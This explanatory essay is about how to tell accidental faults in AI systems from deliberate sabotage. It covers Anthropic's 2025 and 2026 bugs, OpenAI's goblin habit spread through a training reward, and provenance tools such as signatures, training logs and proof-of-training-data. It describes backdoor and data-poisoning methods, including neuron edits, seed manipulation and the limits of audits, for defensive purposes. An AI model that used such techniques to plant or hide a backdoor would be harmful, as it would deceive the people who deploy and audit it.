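The third was harder to find. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random from the most likely. Anthropic's software did some of this arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and some with 32-bit. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. In the 16-bit format both round to about 0.4004, so different parts of the program can treat different tokens as the most likely. As a result, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token altogether.

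Engineers had patched this symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was its cause and removed the patch, which had also been hiding a second fault. This fault sometimes made a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens return completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

Anthropic's usual tests missed all this, and an invented example suggests why. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and misrouting a question makes a wrong answer 20 percentage points more likely. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, which nobody would notice because the score's standard error is about 1.3 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, which a tester might well notice. Privacy rules also kept Anthropic's own engineers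 from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

The company reversed the faulty setting after eight days. It began to roll out a fix for the routing error after 30 days, but the fix did not reach all of its own service until about 16 September, some six weeks after the bug appeared. For the third bug, engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on the specialised chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors, which is about the strongest evidence of a malfunction there can be. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

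Some users had accused Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose to save money. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier notice in which the company denied this, and it repeated the denial in the postmortem. The bugs can explain the complaints without a secret policy, although they don't rule one out, and users had no logs to check. The suspicion had some basis, because Anthropic did want to save computing time and two of the three bugs involved optimisations meant to make the system faster. However, there is no sign that the company wanted worse answers.

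### Why intermittent faults look like sabotage

A saboteur who wants to remain unnoticed would affect few requests, make the damage depend on a hidden condition, and leave the results of standard tests unchanged. The bug in the approximate search had all three features by accident. It behaved rather like a backdoor triggered by batch size. It also came and went depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on, which would look to sabotage investigators like an attempt to avoid inspection.

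Defective hardware can do the same during training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes chips that give wrong results without any error message, often only under certain conditions or after long use. The training loss may look normal throughout, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), or it may suddenly shoot up, depending largely on which machine is at fault. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large disturbances fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave permanent damage. Engineers therefore can't conclude that a model's weights are sound because its training run recovered or its loss curve looked normal.

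Investigators can usefully repeat the same calculation on different machines. An error that appears on only one machine suggests bad hardware, while one that appears wherever the code runs suggests a bug or tampering. Rare faults require many repetitions. If every affected request visibly fails and 16% of requests are affected, 18 good answers in a row rule out the fault with about 95% confidence. If 0.8% are affected, it takes 373. At that lower rate, 20 good answers after reversing a suspicious change are very weak evidence that the fault is gone.

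Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that this kind of randomness gives attackers plausible deniability. It also makes it harder for an innocent engineer to show that a failure was an accident.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures to a specific part of training. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

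The habit could have come from a fashion on the internet, but then it should have spread fairly evenly. When it became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that 66.7% of the goblins came from the 2.5% of responses in which users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Per response, the word was therefore about

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as common with this personality as without it.

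The prompt for that personality asked for playful language but doesn't seem to have mentioned goblins. OpenAI therefore compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures.

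This still did not explain why models mentioned goblins in ordinary conversations. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although only answers with the prompt earned the reward. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Its explanation is that models learned the habit from the reward, some of their answers became training examples, and later models learned the habit from those examples.

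OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 but more common in GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. For that model, the company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its programming tool's prompt. The post doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward for comparison, but the different kinds of evidence support the same explanation.

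The reward scores and training examples showed that the Nerdy prompt was not a planted trigger. An outsider with only the finished model could have found the link with the prompt and might have mistaken the prompt for a planted trigger.

### Why a prompt is easier to trace than training

Anthropic had another run of complaints in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three separate causes. One was a line in the prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had found no problem with it. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect on a wider set of tests. On one of these tests, the limit lowered performance by 3%. They withdrew the limit four days after its release.

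Another cause was a bug in Claude Code. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn after that, which made Claude forgetful. Human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test all missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers looking for it.

| Cause | Where it was | Began | Resolved | Time |
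|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's political instruction | Prompt | 14 May 2025 | By 15 May | Under 2 days |
| Claude Code's length limit | Prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |
| Claude's stray foreign words | Server setting | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Product code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | Routing software | 5 August 2025 | By 16 September on Anthropic's own service | Up to 42 days |
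| Alleged tampering at ByteDance | Training code | June 2024 | Dismissal in August | About 2 months |
| OpenAI's goblins | Training reward | By November 2025 | March 2026 | About 4 months |

The comparison isn't fair, since Grok's fault was impossible to overlook and a few goblins did little harm, but there are good reasons for the order. A prompt is ordinary text, so anyone who compares two versions can see which sentence is new. If the company keeps a version history, it also shows which account made the change and when, unless someone has altered the history. Restoring the old prompt removes the new instruction at once, whereas restoring old training code doesn't undo the changes to the model's weights.

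Changes to a prompt are also quicker to test than changes to training code. If one of a team's 64 changes caused a fault, an investigator can find it in six tests by testing the middle version each time and discarding half of the remaining candidates. Testing a prompt means running the same model with different text, while testing training code may mean training a model again. A small model takes less compute to train but may not show the fault.

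Even someone who can read a model's prompt can't tell from it how the model will respond. After Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their prompts (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

### Evidence of intent

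A program that reproduces a bug shows what went wrong and may make sabotage an unnecessary explanation, but it doesn't show what anyone intended. To establish interference, an investigator has to show that someone made the change on purpose and without permission, but not that they intended the harm.

| Change | Did someone make it on purpose? | Was it authorised? | Did they want the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
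| ByteDance's training code | Yes, says the company; the intern denies wrongdoing | No, says the company | Yes, says the company |
| Grok's prompt | Almost certainly | No, says xAI | Unknown |
| Anthropic's 2025 updates | Yes | Yes | No, says Anthropic, and the bugs fit this |
| OpenAI's reward | Yes | Yes | No, says OpenAI, and the data fit this |

The remaining cause of the 2026 complaints about Claude Code shows why the questions need separate answers. In March, Anthropic reduced how much the tool reasoned by default, because long delays were annoying users. Its own tests had shown that this made the results slightly less intelligent, which it accepted in exchange for speed. Users noticed, and the company reversed the decision in April. The change was deliberate and made the answers somewhat worse, but it was authorised, and Anthropic explained it in a notice in the product. Anthropic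 nevertheless writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is true only if knowingly giving up some quality for speed doesn't count. When critics said that the company had not been open about the problems, it told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the technical causes in full.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend stating a separate confidence level for each claim in a report. For Grok, an outsider could say with high confidence that the chatbot kept raising the subject, because thousands of people could see its posts. Medium confidence seems right for the claim that a changed prompt caused this, which rests on xAI's statement and fits the behaviour's sudden start and end. An outsider can say almost nothing about who did it or why.

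Courts can compel evidence that outsiders never see. In Beijing, an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data, crippling his employer's research. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), a court imprisoned him and ordered him to pay damages. Missing files are much easier to notice than slightly worse weights, and nobody had to explain how a model had learned something. But the engineer apparently wanted the server space for personal use, so he may have deleted the data deliberately without wanting to stop the company's research.

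## Signed models and training records: what they can prove

ByteDance's engineers needed to know who had changed their training code and when. Outsiders who wondered whether a GitHub repository had poisoned DeepSeek-R1 needed to know what the model had trained on. Investigators could answer such questions from records made during development, but only if nobody can secretly change those records afterwards. Cryptography makes it fairly easy to protect a record against later changes, but it is much harder to ensure that the original record was true and complete.

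### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing one weight in a model or one letter in a dataset gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash on a download page is little help if an attacker who replaces the model can also replace the hash. A digital signature on the hash solves this problem, because the attacker can't produce one without the developer's secret signing key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a manifest that lists the hash of every file in the model. The user's software recalculates the hashes and accepts the model only if they all match those in the manifest.

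Besides hashes, developers can sign a statement of how they produced the model and from what data, or a claim about its test scores. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. CoSAI suggests that users who discover a false statement should trust its signer less.

An AI bill of materials can combine such statements by listing a product's base model, datasets and software libraries with their hashes, but it includes only what its author records. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, says that bills of materials, signatures and hashes improve transparency but don't by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

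A tamper-resistant log protects the history of a project as well as its files. Whenever the log receives a new entry $e_i$, such as the name of an employee who replaced a label file, a program hashes the entry together with the previous hash:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},e_i).$$

If someone later edits entry 40, every hash from $h_{40}$ onwards changes. Whoever controls the log could recalculate them all, so somebody outside the company should hold a recent hash for comparison. The holder should be an outsider because, as Banerjee and Aarne warn, senior executives can often override security controls.

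### Valid signatures on malicious files

A signature is only as trustworthy as the account or key that produced it. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attackers behind a computer worm called Miasma hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 software packages. The packages carried signatures under SLSA, a framework for recording how developers build software. The same could happen to a model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a popular signing tool and shows how users check a model against a claimed identity and the login service that verifies that identity. An attacker who takes over the account with that identity could pass the check.

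Hashes also provide no protection if software doesn't check them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents that researchers disclosed in September 2026. Marketplaces had tied each plugin to the hash of a reviewed version. The agents requested that version but never checked that the code they received matched it.

An insider can alter a model after training but before anyone signs it, and the signature will then be valid for the altered model. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Signing protects against a malicious distributor altering the model only if users check the signature and know whose signature to expect, although CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates this risk.

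### Checking how a developer trained a model

A signed statement about training data could still be a lie. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for an auditor to test such a statement, which they call proof-of-training-data. It works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every training example and combines the hashes with a chosen number to produce a random seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples.
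2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment.
3. The developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed and tests whether each checkpoint could have come from the previous one.

For the last step, the auditor makes use of the fact that models briefly remember recent training examples especially well. Let $L(d,W)$ be the loss of a model with weights $W$ on example $d$, and $\bar L(W)$ its average loss on examples held out of training. The memorisation of $d$ is

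$$M(d,W)=\bar L(W)-L(d,W).$$

If the developer trained on $d$ between two checkpoints, $M$ should rise sharply from the first to the second. The change in $M$ for one example is weak evidence, but the average change over many examples is informative.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens over 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each segment of data was strongest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it. Checking 1% of the data was enough to expose several kinds of false record.

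The auditor can also replay a suspicious segment by training again from the earlier checkpoint $W_{i-1}$. Because of small differences in how hardware does arithmetic, the result $\hat W_i$ won't match the reported checkpoint $W_i$ exactly. The auditor therefore compares the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

$$\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|}{\frac12\big(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\big)}.$$

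A small ratio supports the developer's record.

| False record | How the auditor can detect it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints invented by blending two real ones | They don't show the expected memory of recent data |
| Two training runs joined together | The weights jump, and memory of earlier data stops abruptly |
| Data listed but not used | The model remembers too little of the segment |
| A substantial amount of extra data | The weights move unusually far, and a replay gives a different result |
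| A few extra examples | The auditor probably can't |

Checking 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training. Replaying one of the 18 segments would add about 5.6%. If only one segment were falsified, an auditor who picked two at random would have an 11% chance of including it. If half were falsified, the chance of including at least one would be about 76%. A sudden jump in the weights can help the auditor choose better than at random.

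The last row of the table shows a serious limitation for anyone looking for sabotage. The smallest undeclared addition in these experiments was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens, which is nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to poison much larger models. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through a little extra data or small edits to the weights.

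The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training and the developer can't hash it in advance. OpenAI's goblins came from this stage. The protocol relies on heuristic tests, with no proof that they would catch a clever developer.

### From a behaviour back to its examples

Even an accurate list of training data doesn't show which examples caused a behaviour. Training data attribution tries to estimate this. Suppose that a model has given a suspicious answer $x$, and that $z$ is one of its training examples. A step of gradient descent on $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss on $x$ therefore changes by approximately

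$$-\eta\,\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(z).$$

If the product of the two gradients is large and positive, training on $z$ made the suspicious answer more likely.

Looking at examples one at a time can be misleading when there are many of them. If 1,000 poisoned pictures teach the same backdoor, deleting any one may make no difference, as in one of the datasets that Khaddaj and colleagues tested. Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, avoided this by testing groups. They started with a known failure, such as a stop sign that a classifier had labelled as a speed limit, and worked backwards:

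1. Cluster the training examples by how they affect the model's weights.
2. Make the model approximately forget one cluster, without training it again from scratch.
3. If the failure persists, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
4. Divide the remaining examples into new clusters and repeat.

They tested this on six kinds of poisoning in image and malware classifiers. In every case, more than 98.4% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, and they found more than 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The investigator needs the complete training data and at least one observed failure, so the method can't screen a model before it fails. *UTrace* (2024) addressed the same problem for collaborative training, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their data.

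Attribution is much less reliable for large language models. In one of the largest attempts, presented in 2025, Chang and colleagues searched a training text of more than 160 billion tokens for the passages that most influenced a model with 8 billion weights. Their method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the relevant facts. Some influential passages only reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common. An investigator could easily overlook such a passage because it wouldn't look like the source of the behaviour.

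OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training data in a few seconds for exact matches with a model's output. It could help if a model reproduced a planted slogan, but a match doesn't show that the text caused the output. It wouldn't help with subliminal learning, where a model can pick up a preference for owls from training data made up only of numbers.

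In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne still listed as an open problem whether defenders who know what a backdoor does can reliably find the training examples that caused it. Investigators did explain why Claude produced stray Russian and why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, but they relied heavily on human guesses.

Attribution can be useful without being precise, though. If it could place the 250 poisoned documents in the top 0.01% of 260 million, an investigator would have 26,000 documents to read. At a minute each, that would take one person about 11 weeks.

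### One model, four kinds of interference

Suppose a hospital hires a supplier to train a model that sorts referral letters by urgency. In January, the supplier collects 200,000 letters from clinics. In February, a doctor approves the dataset and signs its hash. In March, the supplier trains the model, signs the final checkpoint and puts it on a server for the hospital to download.

The easiest case to detect is an attacker breaking into the server and swapping the checkpoint. The hospital's software hashes the downloaded file, finds that the hash doesn't match the signed one, and rejects the model. This works only if the attacker hasn't also stolen the supplier's signing key.

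Suppose an employee relabels 50 urgent letters as routine after the doctor has approved them. If the training program checks the dataset's hash before it starts, it will not run. If the supplier also kept a hash for each letter, investigators can identify which 50 changed. But a supplier who wants to conceal the change could train on the altered letters and report the approved hash. Proof-of-training-data would probably not catch this, because 50 letters are only 0.025% of the data.

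If a clinic sent the 50 mislabelled letters in January, the records will list them as approved data with correct hashes and signatures, because the doctor approved them without recognising the poisoning. These records help only after someone notices that the model is ignoring urgent cases. Investigators can then see which clinic sent the letters and when, and which other models were trained on them.

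Finally, the supplier might manipulate the random seed or the numbers generated from it to hide a backdoor, as in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues. A log of those numbers doesn't help if the supplier chose them, since replaying the training would reproduce the backdoored model.

To prevent this, the supplier can pick a long secret number $a$ and send the hospital its hash before the hospital reveals its own number $b$. An agreed public program then generates the starting weights from the seed $H(a,b)$. Neither side can steer the result, and the hospital can later check that the supplier used those weights. The scheme of Choi and colleagues also ties the starting weights to a seed, but it lets the developer choose one number that goes into the seed from about 4.3 billion possibilities. An auditor would get more assurance by supplying that number.

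Each of these acts has an innocent counterpart that could leave a similar record:

| Interference | What the records show | Innocent event with a similar record |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint swapped | The file doesn't match its signature | A maintainer uploads a newer version without signing it |
| 50 labels altered after approval | The data doesn't match the approved hash | A colleague corrects real errors without asking for new approval |
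| Poison in the original letters | Everything matches | A busy clinic chooses the wrong code |
| Seed manipulated | The starting weights don't match the agreed seed | An engineer restarts a crashed run with a new seed |

The records narrow the question of intent by identifying a time, a place and perhaps an account. An investigator can then ask the account's owner for an explanation and check that explanation against other evidence, which wouldn't be possible with the weights alone.

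### How far back a record must reach

Many companies adapt someone else's language model, often in several stages, rather than train one from scratch. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study of post-training supply chains, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to an attacker's code running on a user's computer. A training record that covers only the datasets or only the checkpoints would miss poisoning in the other.

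A company could deal with this by recording, for each stage of training, the hashes of the starting checkpoint, the datasets, the code, the settings and the resulting checkpoint. If the checkpoint that leaves one stage doesn't match the one that enters the next, somebody changed the model in between.

The record also has to cover pretraining, because the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived later training on clean data. A company that starts with a downloaded model has to get that part of the record from the original developer.

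Another Microsoft team's work in November 2026 showed why it is worth keeping an authentic copy of each earlier checkpoint. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the team planted backdoors in three open models by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons in each. In one model, it changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of one type. That model issued the planted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the trigger-free sessions that the team checked. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

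Such an edit is hard to find in the finished model but easy to see when the model is compared with the original. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly. If it changed all 12,000 neurons about equally, any seven would account for roughly 0.06% of the total change, whereas here seven account for all of it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft advises users to check a model against the base it supposedly came from, before they first deploy it and whenever someone updates it. AI agents that audited the weights also noticed suspicious edits, but reliable detection required the original.

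A signature wouldn't expose this backdoor if the person who planted it also published and signed the model. The buyer would also need a signature from the base model's developer to know that the comparison starts from the right file.

The finding also weakens Banerjee and Aarne's argument that direct edits to weights deserve a low priority because such edits leave clear traces. They have in mind edits such as random noise, which raises the model's loss. One model that Microsoft's team edited passed 42.05% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, down from 46.59% before the edit. Someone with both scores could notice the drop, but a buyer with only the edited model would see nothing strange in a score of 42%.

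### What developers do and what the rules require

Signing tools are now free and easy to obtain. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, announced one that works with models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, it published a common specification for signatures (OpenSSF, 2025). The chip company NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its report *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

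These signatures mostly show that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it. CoSAI said in September 2025 that the tool was meant to eventually support signed records of how a model was made. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* had criticized developers in 2023 for making general, unverifiable claims about their training data. In November 2026, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* was still proposing that developers sign and record weights and training data so that platforms could verify which checkpoint they run.

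In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to track where their AI data comes from, check it with hashes, sign authorised revisions and log changes in a ledger that allows only additions. The guidance is not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is far too coarse to reveal 250 poisoned documents.

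Banerjee and Aarne want companies to go considerably further. They propose that:

- several people approve each deployment, after an independent check that the model matches the authorised checkpoint
- companies regularly compare the models they are running with reference hashes
- data teams log every filter and transformation they apply
- records of synthetic data name the model that generated each example
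- security staff plant known malicious examples to test whether the data filters still work.

Naming the model behind each synthetic example would help investigators trace subliminal learning to its source.

They don't expect companies to do all this unprompted, so they recommend four government measures. Intelligence agencies would test AI companies' security while private specialists tried to poison their models. NIST would write voluntary security standards, and the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where companies and agencies share information about threats. Research agencies such as IARPA, which ran TrojAI, would fund new work on detection, secure infrastructure and the control of models that may already be compromised.

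The proposals are sensible, but a voluntary standard would least help people who buy models from developers who ignore it. The report also does not estimate what its measures would cost or how many attacks they would prevent.

### Cost and secrecy

The records that take the least computing time to make are also the most reliable. A program that hashes a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes for a terabyte, and it can hash many files at once. Signing the result takes almost no time.

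Full training histories are much more expensive. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that complete provenance may require saving the weights and other data at every training step, and acknowledge that storage would become a bottleneck. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes two terabytes. Saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, even without the other data. Saving one every 1,000 steps, as Choi and colleagues did, would take 200 terabytes, which a company that can train such a model can afford. The controls also slow people down. Keeping the teams that build data filters apart makes it harder for an insider to learn how to get past every filter, but it may also make the filters worse.

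Secrecy is probably the greater obstacle. An auditor who checks a training run needs the data, code and weights, and hardware that can replay part of the run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicted that commercial concerns would make developers reluctant to reveal such records. Choi and colleagues suggest first giving the auditor only hashes, then opening the files on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

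Even a list of hashes reveals something about the data, because anyone who has a document can hash it and look it up. A developer facing copyright claims might not want that. But such a list could have helped to settle the argument about DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek had published a hash of every file it collected, before cleaning or splitting the text, anyone could have hashed the files in Pliny's repository and searched the list for them. A match would have shown that DeepSeek had collected the jailbreaks, though not that R1 had learned anything from them. The lack of a match would not have ruled out an edited copy in the data.
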